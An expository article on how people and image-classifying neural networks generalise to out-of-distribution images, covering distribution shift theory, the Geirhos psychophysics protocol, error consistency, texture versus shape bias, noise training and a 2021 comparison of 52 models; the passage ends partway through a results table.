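# Out-of-distribution generalisation in people and neural networks: the roles of data and architecture

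## Out-of-distribution tests and how people and networks are compared

Out-of-distribution generalisation is the ability of a person or network to give correct answers on cases that differ systematically from those it learned from. People are good at this in vision. They can recognise a car through sleet, in a blurred newspaper photograph or in a few pencil strokes. Artificial neural networks, which are computer programs that learn from examples by adjusting millions of internal numbers, long lacked this ability. Networks that matched people on ordinary photographs failed on blurred or noisy versions of the same photographs. The best networks have since caught up with people on many such tests, and researchers disagree about why. Some credit the number of pictures that newer networks learn from, while others credit the kinds of pictures, the networks' internal design or the training methods.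 Any answer depends on how researchers test people and networks side by side, and on what "different from what it learned" means for each.

### One photograph, two tests

A network trained on a million labelled photographs will very probably output "dog" when given a photograph of a dog on a lawn. If heavy noise is added, shifting the brightness of every pixel by a random amount, most people still recognise the dog, but the pixel values entering the network no longer resemble those of any training photograph.

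A learner's training examples come from the training distribution, which assigns a probability to every possible pair of picture and label. An in-distribution test draws new examples from the same distribution, such as photographs of new dogs taken and selected in the same way. An out-of-distribution (OOD) test draws examples from a distribution whose statistics differ systematically, while the correct answer stays defined. The difference between the two distributions is called the distribution shift. OOD accuracy is the share of correct answers on an OOD test, and robustness is how well a learner maintains its accuracy under the shift. Adversarial robustness is a separate problem that concerns pictures somebody has altered on purpose to fool a network. Networks that are more accurate on ordinary photographs tend to have higher OOD accuracy too, so surveys of many networks often report effective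 robustness, which is the OOD accuracy above what a network's accuracy on ordinary photographs predicts.

The probability of a picture x with the label y is the product of p(x), the probability of the picture, and p(y|x), the probability of the label given the picture. A shift can change either factor. In a covariate shift, p(x) changes but p(y|x) does not, so the pictures look different but the rule that assigns correct labels is the same. Noise on the dog is an example. So is a case described in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025), in which a vision model that learned from daytime images has to work at night. In a label shift, the categories change in frequency but the pictures within each category look as before, as in a test where every second photograph shows a dog. In a concept shift, the labelling rule itself changes, as when two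 people disagree about whether the same newsletter is spam.

*Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2021) tabulates the three kinds this way, but usage varies. The 2025 survey *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* uses "concept shift" to mean the appearance of new categories at test time. Comparisons of people with networks are almost entirely about covariate shift, because scoring both on the same picture requires a single right answer that both could give.

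### How an image network learns

An image classifier receives a picture as a grid of numbers. A picture of the common size, 224 by 224 pixels with three colour values per pixel, contains 150,528 numbers. The network uses them to compute a score for each category, and a last step, the softmax, turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one. Training begins with random values for the network's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The training program feeds in a batch of labelled pictures, compares the network's probabilities with the correct labels, and adjusts every parameter slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. It repeats this many thousands of times.

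The training objective is the quantity that the procedure optimises. For labelled pictures it is usually cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct label. If the correct label is "dog" and the network gives it a probability of 0.9, the loss is about 0.1; at a probability of 0.1, the loss is about 2.3. Other objectives need no category labels. Some self-supervised methods train a network to produce similar internal descriptions of two altered versions of one photograph and different descriptions of different photographs. CLIP, a family of models that OpenAI first released in 2021, learned by matching images with their captions.

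Most of the networks compared with people have one of two designs, or architectures. A convolutional network (CNN) applies the same small filters, often three by three pixels, at every position in the picture. Each filter responds to a simple local pattern such as an edge, and later layers combine these responses into larger patterns such as a snout or a wheel. This design has two assumptions built in, that neighbouring pixels belong together and that a pattern useful in one part of the picture is useful elsewhere. A vision transformer (ViT) instead cuts the picture into patches, for example 196 patches of 16 by 16 pixels for a picture of the usual size. In every layer, an operation called attention updates each patch with information from all the others, weighted by their content. The first layer can therefore combine information from a patch with an ear and a patch with a tail, whereas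 a CNN needs several layers to connect distant parts. A ViT has less information about neighbouring pixels built in, so it must learn more of it from pictures.

If every dog in a training set stood on grass and no other animal did, a network could reach a perfect training score by detecting either dogs or grass, and the data would not favour either solution. Grass would then be a shortcut, a cue that predicts the answer in training but fails when conditions change. A learner's inductive bias leads it to favour one solution over others that fit the training data equally well. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020) traces this bias to the architecture, training data, loss function and optimisation procedure. *Evading the Simplicity Bias* (2021) describes inductive biases as determining what the learned function does away from the training examples, which is what an OOD test measures.

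Training sets differ in size by a factor of several hundred. The standard version of ImageNet, a public collection of labelled photographs, has about 1.3 million training images in 1,000 classes, and a larger version has 14 million in some 21,000 classes. *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues, 2021) tested 52 models, some of them trained on 300 million, 400 million or 940 million images. Web collections have since passed a billion images.

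These figures are dataset sizes, meaning the number of different examples. The sample size is the total number of examples shown during training, including repeats, and can be far larger. In one set of experiments in *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018) trained networks for 100 passes over roughly a fifth of ImageNet, so the dataset size was about 260,000 and the sample size about 26 million. Augmentation makes the distinction less clear because it randomly alters each picture every time it is shown. The hundred versions of a dog picture may all differ in their pixels, but they still show the same dog. The distinction also matters in comparisons with people, who see an enormous number of images of a fairly small number of rooms, faces and streets.

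### Two routes to a good score

Suppose a network does label the noisy dog correctly. An inequality from learning theory helps to sort the possible reasons. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, asked when a classifier trained on one distribution, the source, can be expected to work on another, the target. Their setting is yes-or-no classification, so let the task be "dog or no dog", with clean photographs as the source and noisy ones as the target. For every classifier *h* in the set *H* of classifiers that the learner could possibly produce,

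$$\varepsilon_T(h) \;\le\; \varepsilon_S(h) \;+\; \tfrac{1}{2}\, d_{H\Delta H}(S,T) \;+\; \lambda .$$

The left side is the target error, the probability of a wrong answer on a noisy picture. The first term on the right is the source error, the same probability for clean pictures. The second term measures how far apart the two distributions are for classifiers of this type. Any two classifiers in *H* disagree on some fraction of clean pictures and some fraction of noisy ones. The largest difference between these two fractions, over all possible pairs, is half the divergence *d*. The last term, λ, is the lowest sum of source error and target error that any single classifier in *H* achieves.

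The proof compares *h* with the best joint classifier, *h\**. On noisy pictures, *h* can be wrong only where *h\** is wrong or where the two disagree. By the definition of the divergence, their disagreement rate is at most half the divergence higher on noisy pictures than on clean ones. On clean pictures, they can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong. Combining these three facts gives the bound.

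Suppose the classifier errs on 3% of clean photographs and λ is 5%. If *H* contains two classifiers that disagree on 2% of clean pictures and 30% of noisy ones, half the divergence is at least 28 percentage points, so the bound on the classifier's error under noise is at least 3 + 28 + 5 = 36%, although the true error might be 4%. When *H* is as large as it is for a modern network, the bound is often too high to be informative. *Mathematical Challenges in Deep Learning* (2023) notes that bounds of this kind are hard to verify in practice and often vacuous.

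Chen and Xia (2026) raise a more basic objection in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts*. Bounds of this kind either rely on a loose joint-error term, as this one does, or directly compare the source and target labelling rules. That comparison is ill-defined if the target contains pictures that never occur in the source, because the source labelling rule has no determinate value for them. For example, a set of clean photographs doesn't determine the right label for the noisy dog. People call it a dog because they know which photograph it came from or because they can still make out the animal. Chen and Xia instead propose pairing each target picture with nearby source pictures and comparing their labels.

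Even where the bound gives little information about the size of an error, its terms distinguish two explanations of a good OOD score. One is coverage, meaning that the training data already contain the test condition or something close to it. Adding noisy photographs to the training set, for example, moves the source distribution towards the target. If a share π of the training pictures comes from the noisy distribution, the divergence is multiplied by exactly 1 − π, so it falls by only 1% when one picture in a hundred is noisy. In a web collection of 400 million images, though, one in a hundred is four million pictures, which may be enough to learn the condition even though the divergence has barely changed. The worst-case theory does not determine how much coverage is enough, and only experiments that vary the training data can.

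The second explanation is extrapolation, in which the learner's inductive bias carries over to conditions it has never met. In the bound, this appears as a restriction on *H*. If every classifier in *H* gave the same answer to a photograph and to its noisy version, any two of them would disagree equally often on both distributions, so the divergence would be zero and success on clean photographs would transfer fully to noisy ones. But restricting *H* can also raise λ, because a set of classifiers that ignores fine detail may contain none that can tell a husky from a wolf. The bound also covers every classifier that the learner could produce, so it leaves out training's strong tendency to find some of them and not others, which matters in practice.

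Experiments with two types of noise show the difference between coverage and extrapolation. In 2018, Geirhos and colleagues trained one network on photographs with uniform noise, in which every pixel shifts by a random amount. It beat people on uniform noise, which its training had covered. Another network, trained on salt-and-pepper noise, in which random pixels turn black or white, had to extrapolate to uniform noise and performed at chance, although the two types look much alike to people.

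In-distribution and OOD data are fairly easy to tell apart for networks trained on ImageNet, because anyone can inspect the training set. This is harder for networks trained on web data, and Geirhos and colleagues (2021) called the boundary blurry for models with large proprietary training sets. They thought CLIP's training data was unlikely to include many of their stranger distortions, but likely to include more greyscale and low-contrast images than ImageNet. The same test can therefore measure extrapolation in one model and training-data coverage in another.

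### The laboratory protocol

In the protocol that Geirhos and colleagues introduced in 2018 and followed closely in 2021, an observer sits in a darkened room at a fixed distance from a calibrated screen. A picture appears for 200 milliseconds, followed by random noise for another 200, and the observer then clicks on one of 16 everyday categories. Five are animals (dog, cat, bird, bear and elephant), five are vehicles (car, truck, bicycle, boat and airplane) and six are household objects (chair, clock, bottle, knife, oven and keyboard). All 16 occur equally often, so random guessing scores 6.25%. The network receives the same pictures and has to choose from the same list. Each of these design choices favours either people or networks.

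Sorting pictures into sixteen broad categories is easier for people than using ImageNet's 1,000 classes. Those classes include more than a hundred breeds of dog, and most people asked to name one of these animals would simply say "dog". The best-known estimate of human error on the full task, described in *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* (2015), is 5.1% with five guesses allowed per picture. It came from an annotator who had trained on the classes beforehand and had example pictures on screen. Even so, the main causes of error were fine distinctions between similar classes and not knowing that a class existed, neither of which has much to do with seeing. Broad categories remove both problems. They also make the task easier for the network, since mistaking a terrier for a spaniel no longer counts as an error.

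The brief display favours networks in these comparisons. Most of the image networks tested are feedforward, meaning that information passes once from input to output. The brain also has many connections that run backwards and sideways, and people given more time can move their eyes, look again and reconsider. Showing the picture for 200 milliseconds limits people to roughly one glance, and the noise shown afterwards, called a mask, disrupts further processing as far as psychophysical methods allow. The human score therefore measures accuracy after roughly one glance, and people with more time might do better, as Geirhos and colleagues acknowledged in 2021. A claim that a network "exceeds human accuracy" on such a test applies only to these viewing conditions.

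Showing every participant the same pictures makes it possible to compare errors image by image, though it gives neither side an advantage in accuracy. In 2018, different observers saw different pictures, which was enough to compare averages but not to check whether a person and a network failed on the same image. For the 2021 paper, the group collected the data again with shared pictures. Each experiment has only four to ten observers, and each observer sees 160 to 1,280 images.

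Preparation slightly favours people. According to the appendices of *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision*, every observer first did 320 practice trials on undistorted pictures, with a beep after each mistake, and could earn a bonus for good performance. The main experiment gave no feedback on individual trials, but observers may still adapt over several hundred distorted pictures, whereas the network's parameters stay fixed.

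The group excluded the easiest level of each distortion from the summary scores because it is close to an ordinary photograph. It also excluded every level at which people averaged below 20% accuracy. The second exclusion is reasonable because people's errors when guessing don't reveal how they see. But it also removes levels where a network might succeed and people cannot, which slightly favours people in the summary scores.

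The last step is to translate the network's 1,000 classes into 16 categories. The experimenters could have retrained the network's final layer on the 16 categories, but retraining involves many small decisions, any of which might favour one model over another. Instead, they used WordNet, a database that arranges English words by meaning, to assign 227 of the ImageNet classes to the 16 categories. The network's probabilities for the classes in each category then have to be combined. In 2018 the group described adding them up. With this method, if a network gave all 227 classes the same probability, "dog" would always win because it contains over a hundred breeds. The 2020 and 2021 papers use the average, which would give all 16 categories the same score in that situation. Probability theory also supports averaging here. Dogs are common in ImageNet but make up only one in sixteen of the test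 pictures. Dividing by the number of fine classes corrects for this difference, which is called a label shift.

### Measuring the gap

The simplest comparison sets the OOD accuracy of a network beside that of people. Averages can mislead, however. A network that beats people by 20 percentage points on blurred pictures and trails them by 20 on sketches has the same average as they do. The accuracy difference, as Geirhos and colleagues defined it in 2021, squares the gap before averaging:

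$$A(m)=\operatorname*{mean}_{d}\ \operatorname*{mean}_{h}\ \operatorname*{mean}_{c}\ (p_h-p_m)^2$$

Here *p_h* is the accuracy of a human observer *h* and *p_m* that of the model *m*, both in the same condition *c* of a test set *d*, such as one noise level. The formula averages the squared gap over the conditions in a test set, then over its observers, and finally over all the test sets. The network in the example scores 0.2² = 0.04 on both tests, so its overall score is 0.04. A score of zero means that the model and the observers are equally accurate in every condition. Being more accurate than people raises the score as much as being less accurate by the same amount, so the measure gauges similarity to people and should not be used to measure skill.

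Equal accuracy can still hide different ways of seeing. Two observers may each miss 50 pictures in 1,000 and have none of them in common. To detect this, Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, introduced error consistency, an application of Cohen's kappa, a statistic that social scientists use for agreement between raters. It starts from the observed agreement *c_obs*, the share of pictures on which two observers are both right or both wrong. Some agreement arises by chance. If the observers have accuracies *p₁* and *p₂* and their errors are independent, the expected agreement is

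$$c_{\mathrm{exp}} = p_1p_2 + (1-p_1)(1-p_2),$$

and error consistency is the part of the remaining room for agreement that they actually fill:

$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\mathrm{obs}}-c_{\mathrm{exp}}}{1-c_{\mathrm{exp}}}.$$

Suppose two observers each classify 95% of pictures correctly. If their errors were independent, they would both be right on 0.95 × 0.95 = 90.25% of pictures and both wrong on 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25%, giving an expected agreement of 90.5%. If they actually agree on 95%, then κ = (0.95 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905) ≈ 0.47. Out of 1,000 pictures, each observer misses 50, and they share 25 of those misses, where chance would give two or three. Half of each observer's errors are therefore not shared, even though the two agree on 95% of pictures. If they shared no errors, they would agree on 90% of pictures and κ would be about −0.05, rising to 1 if they shared all of them.

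Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, interpret kappa in terms of copying. For two equally accurate observers, kappa is the share of pictures on which one would have to copy the other's result, and answer independently on the rest, to produce their level of agreement. A kappa of 0.47 corresponds to copying on 47% of the pictures.

Kappa is harder to interpret when accuracies differ. Suppose a person is right on 90% of pictures and a network on 60%. Their agreement is highest, at 70%, when the network misses every picture that the person misses. Expected agreement is 58%, so kappa cannot exceed 0.12 / 0.42 ≈ 0.29. A low value may therefore reflect only a gap in accuracy. Klein and colleagues point out that published comparisons often paired people with networks of very different accuracy, while people were close to one another in accuracy, which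 allowed higher kappa between them.

The other weakness is that estimates of kappa are noisy. In their simulations, the 95% confidence interval still spans about 0.2 at 400 pictures, roughly the size of the difference between human and machine agreement in the 2021 data. They recommend at least 1,000 pictures per observer and accuracies near 75%. Averaging over many conditions also reduces the noise. Their reanalysis of the 2021 results still supported the main finding, that people agree with one another more than networks agree with people, but it did not support many of the differences between networks.

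Kappa also does not depend on which wrong answer was given. A person who takes the noisy dog for a cat and a network that outputs "knife" count as agreeing, since both are wrong. Shared errors do not prove a shared method, either. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann treat them as a necessary but not sufficient condition, and give the example of two sorting programs that use different procedures but always return the same list. Other measures concern the cues behind a decision. Shape bias, for example, measures how often a choice follows an object's shape when its texture points to another category.

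### What "out-of-distribution" means for a person

An OOD test is defined relative to a training distribution. For a network trained on ImageNet, that distribution is a stored set of images, but nobody has such a set for a person. Ma and Peters (2020), in *A neural network walks into a lab*, observe that a participant arrives at the laboratory already shaped by neural architecture, environment, development and evolution. Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026), in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, conclude that "out-of-distribution" has no clear meaning for people because they have no finite, controlled training set to deviate from.

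The difficulty affects how to interpret the human scores. Sketches are out-of-distribution for a network that has learned almost only from photographs, but most people have looked at drawings since early childhood. If people do better on sketches, it may be because their experience already covers them while the network has to extrapolate, and the result is then weak evidence about whose inductive bias is better. The same applies to blur, which people know from twilight, fog and poor eyesight. Some of the other distortions are less familiar. Geirhos and colleagues argued in 2018 that people had certainly never met many of their exact manipulations, and that human performance on them therefore shows that a high level of generalisation is possible in principle. They gave the everyday example of a carnival parade, where somebody who has never stood in a shower of confetti can still recognise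 what is behind it.

That argument holds for exact manipulations but is weaker for similar ones. Falling snow is a kind of noise, and a lifetime of snow, rain and dirty windows might cover confetti in the way that a large web collection might cover greyscale. Researchers have tried two ways round the problem. *The developmental trajectory of object recognition robustness* (2022) tests children of different ages and puts rough bounds on how many images they can have seen. Xu and colleagues instead make no reference to training and rank each distortion by how far it lowers human accuracy. Their scale makes tests comparable in difficulty for people, but it does not show whether those people extrapolated or had met something like the test before.

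## Early laboratory tests, in which people were ahead

In the first comparisons to use this protocol, from 2017 and 2018, people were more robust than networks to nearly every distortion. The best networks have since largely closed the accuracy gap on such tests. The early work is still relevant to the causes of robustness, because some of it changed the networks' training images rather than only comparing networks that were already trained.

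### Accuracy and errors under distortion

Geirhos, Janssen and colleagues (2017), in *Comparing deep neural networks against humans*, compared students with AlexNet, GoogLeNet and VGG-16, three convolutional networks trained on ImageNet. In one experiment, both classified grey, low-contrast photographs with and without uniform noise, which shifted every pixel by a random amount of up to a tenth of the brightness range. The noise reduced people's accuracy from 80.5% to 75.1%, VGG-16's from 89.9% to 44.0%, GoogLeNet's from 81.7% to 34.0%, and AlexNet's from 70.0% to 19.3%.

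Another experiment used eidolons, computer-generated distortions that scramble a picture's local structure so that objects look roughly as they do in the corner of the eye. At a medium strength (a "reach" of 8 on a scale from 1 to 128), people averaged 75.3% accuracy and the three networks 38.3%. Geirhos and colleagues thought it very unlikely that anyone had extensive experience of eidolons, so familiarity is a poor explanation for people's lead.

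The 2018 study extended the comparison to twelve distortions and 82,880 human trials, using VGG-19, GoogLeNet and the much deeper ResNet-152. People and networks did about equally well on greyscale pictures and pictures with inverted colours. People were slightly ahead on low contrast, phase noise (which shifts the wave patterns that make up a picture) and pictures with equalised power spectra. Their lead was larger on uniform noise, blur, rotation, the three kinds of eidolon and high-pass filtering, which leaves only fine detail.

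According to the supplement, Geirhos and colleagues took their test pictures from ImageNet's training set, so the networks had probably already learned from the undistorted originals. This favoured the networks, and the gap might have been wider with new photographs.

People and networks also made increasingly different errors as the noise grew. In the 2017 noise experiment, the group compared them at noise levels that made them about equally accurate, which meant giving people much more noise. They confused much the same categories when both were about 80% correct, but their confusions differed substantially at 46% and 17%. As the noise grew, each network increasingly favoured a single category. At a noise width of 0.35, meaning shifts of up to 35% of the brightness range, AlexNet classified 92% of the pictures as "bottle" and GoogLeNet 86%, while VGG-16 classified 62.5% as "dog". People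 still spread their answers over all 16 categories.

In 2018 ResNet-152 showed the same pattern, favouring "bottle" under strong uniform noise and "dog" or "bird" under phase noise. The frequency of these categories in the training data did not fully explain the preference. Geirhos and colleagues tried to remove it by drawing each answer at random according to the network's probabilities. When they made a ResNet-50's answers as varied as people's in this way, at a noise width of 0.1, its accuracy fell below 10%, compared with about 75% for people. Under strong uniform noise and strong eidolon distortion, all three of the main networks became more confident again as the picture got worse.

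### Training on the distortions

In 2018, Geirhos and colleagues listed three possible reasons for the gap between people and networks: the architecture, the training data and the training method. To investigate, they kept one architecture, ResNet-50, and changed the pictures it learned from.

They first trained nine networks from scratch on the same ImageNet photographs from the 16 categories. One network was trained on ordinary colour photographs and another on greyscale versions. Each of the other seven was trained on images with a single type of distortion, at a strength the training program picked at random for each image. They then tested every network on every condition. The table gives accuracies in percent for the intermediate strengths they reported. Chance accuracy is 6.25%.

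| Test condition | People | Network trained on colour photographs | Network trained on this distortion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrast reduced to 5% | 47.6 | 13.1 | 89.4 |
| Blur (standard deviation 7 pixels) | 49.8 | 21.1 | 92.6 |
| High-pass filter (standard deviation 0.7 pixels) | 48.5 | 18.9 | 78.4 |
| Phase noise (90°) | 57.4 | 23.3 | 81.4 |
| Rotation (90°) | 78.5 | 36.5 | 89.0 |
| Uniform noise (width 0.35) | 45.6 | 6.2 | 80.3 |
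| Salt-and-pepper noise (20% of pixels) | not tested | 6.1 | 79.4 |

In every row with human data, the specialised network beat people, often by more than 30 percentage points. ResNet-50 with ordinary training could therefore handle each distortion, as long as the training data included it. The size of the lead is less certain, because the group tested these networks on photographs it had also used to train them.

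The advantage rarely carried over to other distortions. Training on one distortion slightly improved performance on a few others and worsened it on some. The network trained on salt-and-pepper noise scored 10.2% on uniform noise, and the one trained on uniform noise scored 6.2% on salt-and-pepper noise.

The group next tested whether training on a wider range of distortions would help. They trained nine networks for twice as long as before, eight of them on an even mixture of uniform noise and one other condition. The scores of these eight improved, but longer training may account for most of the gain, because the ninth network, trained only on uniform noise, also improved on it, from 80.3% to 89.8%. Finally, the group trained two networks on eight conditions each, including clean photographs but leaving out one type of noise. Both networks did well on all eight. The network trained without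 uniform noise scored 11.0% on it, and the network trained without salt-and-pepper noise scored 13.6% on that.

These results suggested that a network learns to recognise dogs under a particular condition and does not learn what dogs look like in general. All the networks had trained on the same dogs. If a network trained on noisy pictures had learned what dogs look like, it should still have recognised some of them when the type of noise changed, as people appear to, and certainly when the noise was removed. But the network trained on uniform noise recognised only 8.1% of ordinary colour photographs, which were the easiest pictures in the experiment for people. Colour and full contrast were also new to this network, because its training pictures had all been grey and low in contrast.

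Geirhos and colleagues concluded that adding distorted images to the training data might not be enough, because the number of possible distortions is unlimited. This conclusion was somewhat broader than the experiment supported, since it used one architecture, a fifth of ImageNet and at most eight conditions.

### Noise training that carried over

Three years later, another laboratory obtained a more favourable result. Jang, McCormack and Tong (2021), in *Noise-trained deep neural networks effectively predict human vision*, began with a comparison of 20 people and eight networks on two kinds of noise. In Gaussian noise every pixel varies independently, as on an untuned television. In phase-scrambled noise neighbouring pixels vary together, and the result looks like cloud. They mixed an object picture *S* with a noise picture *N* to get the test picture

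$$T = w\,S + (1-w)\,N,$$

and measured the value of *w* at which an observer reached 50% accuracy. A lower threshold means better recognition. People needed 0.255 in Gaussian noise and 0.315 in cloudy noise, while the networks needed 0.535 and 0.446. The networks were therefore worse overall and also found the opposite kind of noise harder. This was surprising, because averaging over neighbouring pixels cancels much of the independent noise, and a convolutional network could in principle learn to do that.

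Jang and colleagues then further trained a VGG-19, already trained on ImageNet, on a mixture of clean pictures and pictures with both kinds of noise. After this, its thresholds were lower than those of all 20 people, and like them it did worse with cloudy noise than with Gaussian noise.

They also tested whether the network and people found the same pictures difficult. Twenty observers watched each of 800 objects emerge slowly from Gaussian noise and pressed a key once they could name it, which gave a human threshold for every picture. The noise-trained network's thresholds correlated with the human ones at 0.53, compared with 0.24 for a VGG-19 given the same amount of extra training on clean pictures only. Thresholds from two halves of the human group correlated at 0.94, so the noise-trained network left most of the variation in human thresholds across pictures unexplained.

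The brain comparison supported the same conclusion. Eight people in a scanner looked at 16 objects, each shown clean and in both kinds of noise. For every pair of these 48 pictures, the researchers calculated how similar the brain's responses to the two were, and did the same for each layer of the networks. From the fourth layer upwards, the noise-trained network matched the brain's pattern of similarities better than the standard network did.

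The transfer results conflict most directly with the 2018 study. Networks trained on Gaussian noise also became better at salt-and-pepper noise. Training on cloudy noise improved recognition of high-pass filtered pictures but somewhat worsened recognition of blurred ones. The researchers then trained a version on both kinds of noise and all 1,000 ImageNet categories, and tested it on 102 web photographs of vehicles in rain, snow or fog. It outperformed a standard VGG-19 on these and equalled it on 102 photographs of vehicles in clear conditions. But a network trained on only one of the two main noise types did not improve on the other.

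Several differences in design could explain the disagreement:

- Jang and colleagues started from a network that had already learned from all of ImageNet, whereas the 2018 networks started from random parameters.
- They mixed clean pictures into the noise training. This cannot be the whole explanation, because the two 2018 networks that trained on eight conditions also saw clean pictures and still failed on the missing noise.
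- They tested on photographs that had played no part in training. That makes a test harder, so it does not explain why their networks did better.
- Their noise was Gaussian and their main network was VGG-19, while the 2018 networks were ResNet-50s that learned uniform noise on low-contrast pictures.

Earlier training on ImageNet may explain the difference between the two studies, since it gives a network features for clean objects that noise training can then adapt. But the studies differ in too many other ways to isolate its effect. Jang and colleagues attribute the success with real weather to statistical properties that weather shares with artificial noise. If they are right, the training partly covered the test condition, so the result is weaker evidence about extrapolation to unrelated conditions.

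### The cue-conflict test

Neither study shows whether a network recognises an object by its shape or by its texture. Jang and colleagues mapped the regions of each picture that mattered most to their networks, but a region such as a cat's head contains both an outline and fur. Many researchers had assumed that convolutional networks combine edges into parts and parts into whole shapes, but the networks might instead rely mainly on texture, such as fur, feathers or the repeated keys of a keyboard. Networks do much worse than people on black silhouettes and line drawings, which remove texture, but this could instead be because such pictures look quite unlike the photographs that the networks learned from.

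In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (2018), Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues therefore made pictures in which shape and texture point to different answers. They collected 160 photographs of objects on white backgrounds and 48 pictures of textures, such as patches of elephant skin, and kept only pictures that all four of their test networks classified correctly. They then combined objects with textures by style transfer, a method that adjusts an image until it has the layout of one picture and the local patterns of another. This produced 1,280 images, including one with the outline of a cat and the skin of an elephant. The researchers gave the ten human observers instructions that favoured neither shape nor texture, and told them that there was no right or wrong answer.

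Shape bias counts only the answers that match one of the two cues:

$$\text{shape bias}=\frac{N_{\text{shape}}}{N_{\text{shape}}+N_{\text{texture}}}.$$

Suppose a network gives the shape category for 170 pictures, the texture category for 600 and some other category for the remaining 510. Its shape bias is 170 / 770, or 22%, because the measure excludes the 510 other answers. A high shape bias therefore does not imply high accuracy, which matters here because many of the pictures were hard for both people and networks to recognise.

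Nearly everyone classified a cat with elephant skin as a cat, while the networks more often classified it as an elephant. People had a shape bias of 95.9%, compared with 42.9% for AlexNet, 31.2% for GoogLeNet, 22.1% for ResNet-50 and 17.2% for VGG-16.

To test whether the architecture caused this reliance on texture, Geirhos and colleagues gave every ImageNet photograph the style of a painting chosen at random from a collection of 79,434. Texture then no longer predicted the category, but overall shape mostly did. A ResNet-50 trained on these stylised pictures had a shape bias of 81%. The same architecture can therefore rely mainly on texture or on shape, depending on its training pictures.

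Another test showed how little shape information a network needs to classify ImageNet pictures. BagNets are modified ResNet-50s that can use only small patches of a picture and cannot relate distant parts to each other. With patches of 9 by 9 pixels, a BagNet had the right label among its five best guesses for 70.0% of ordinary ImageNet pictures. When trained and tested on stylised pictures, the BagNet scored 10.0% on the same measure and a full ResNet-50 scored 79.0%.

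Unlike the earlier noise training, training on the stylised pictures improved robustness to distortions the network had not seen. The ResNet-50 trained on them had seen no noise, contrast reduction or eidolons, but it beat the standard ResNet-50 on almost every distortion from the 2018 comparison and came close to people. The exception was blur, possibly because the paintings contain so much sharp detail. The group attributed the gain to the network's use of shape, which stays fairly stable when noise or snow disrupts local texture. That is plausible but unproven, because stylisation also exposed the network to a far greater variety of colours and surfaces, which might have helped by itself.

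Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, argue that forcing a choice between conflicting cues confounds the measurement. They instead suppress shape, texture or colour and measure how much an observer relies on each. The two methods can give different results for the same network, which might choose texture whenever the cues conflict but still recognise most objects from shape when texture is missing. The 22% and 81% are therefore best taken as measures of preference when cues conflict.

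### Shortcuts, and a confound

Geirhos and colleagues suggested that networks trained on ImageNet were taking a "shortcut" by relying on texture, because nothing in training pushes a network to learn much else if texture is enough to get the labels right. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* extended this idea in 2020 and proposed that many failures of deep learning are symptoms of the same problem. It also drew parallels with comparative psychology, education and linguistics, and suggested that shortcut learning may be common to biological and artificial learners. For example, a student who memorises past exam answers can pass without understanding the subject, and this only becomes apparent when the questions change.

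The shortcut account fits the texture results well. It could also explain the fragility under noise, since pixel noise destroys fine texture first. It fits the noise-training results less directly. Uniform noise looked the same in every category, so it could not have been a cue to the label. To explain these results by shortcuts, we must also assume that the network learned whichever features remained usable under the noise used in training, and that those features failed under another type.

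Shortcut learning also does not explain why people avoid the texture shortcut, and the early comparisons could not settle the question. The standard networks in the Tübingen studies differed in depth and layout, but all were convolutional, trained on ImageNet and given the same kind of training objective. Differences among them, such as AlexNet's higher shape bias, must come from their design or the details of their training. But the difference between all of them and people could come from anything the networks shared, including their dataset. The experiments with noisy and stylised pictures held the architecture fixed and showed that changing the composition of the training data alone can greatly change a network's robustness. None of them used a dataset much larger than ImageNet or compared convolutional networks with a fundamentally different design, so they could not show how much either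 change would narrow the gap between networks and people.

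## The 2021 comparison of 52 models with people

By 2021, researchers had published networks trained on hundreds of millions of images, and others that used transformers instead of convolutions. In *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision*, Geirhos and colleagues gave 52 published models and 90 human observers the same OOD tests. The models with larger training sets were much more accurate, while most changes to the training objective made little difference. This is the main source for the claim that data and architecture explain robustness better than objectives or special algorithms do. But the study compared finished models, which usually differ in several ways at once, and its evidence is much stronger for some factors than for others.

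### Tests and models

Twelve of the 17 test sets use the distortions from the 2018 study, such as noise, blur, low contrast, rotation and eidolons. The other five contain sketches, stylised pictures, edge drawings, black silhouettes and the cue-conflict pictures. People completed 85,120 trials, including 16,000 from the group's earlier work on edges, silhouettes and cue conflicts.

For the distortions, the group reused the 2018 photographs from ImageNet's training set, which again favoured nearly all the models. The main exception was CLIP, which was trained on captioned web images.

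According to the paper's labels, 40 of the 52 models learned only from ImageNet's 1.3 million training pictures. They comprise 24 standard convolutional networks, eight self-supervised networks, five ResNet-50s from a study of adversarial training, and three vision transformers. The other twelve learned from more:

- Six BiT-M (Big Transfer) networks and two vision transformers used the larger ImageNet, with 14 million pictures.
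- Noisy Student, a very large convolutional network, used 300 million images with labels that another network had generated.
- CLIP used 400 million images with captions from the web.
- Two SWSL networks ("semi-weakly supervised learning") used 940 million images.

The table shows selected results. OOD accuracy is the average over all 17 test sets, and error consistency is the average kappa between the model and the human observers.

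| Model | Training images | OOD accuracy (%) | Error consistency with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy Student (convolutional) | 300 million | 82.9 | 0.169 |
| ViT-L (transformer) | 14 million | 73.3 | 0.206 |
| CLIP (transformer) | 400 million | 70.8 | 0.281 |
| ViT-L (transformer) | 1.3 million (disputable) | 70.6 | 0.222 |
| SWSL ResNeXt-101 (convolutional) | 940 million | 69.8 | 0.237 |
| SWSL ResNet-50 (convolutional) | 940 million | 67.7 | 0.211 |
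| SimCLR ResNet-50, four times the usual width | 1.3 million | 67.7 | 0.179 |
| BiT-M ResNet-50 (convolutional) | 14 million | 65.4 | 0.240 |
| DenseNet-201 (convolutional) | 1.3 million | 62.1 | 0.212 |
| ViT-S (transformer) | 1.3 million | 57.9 | 0.216 |
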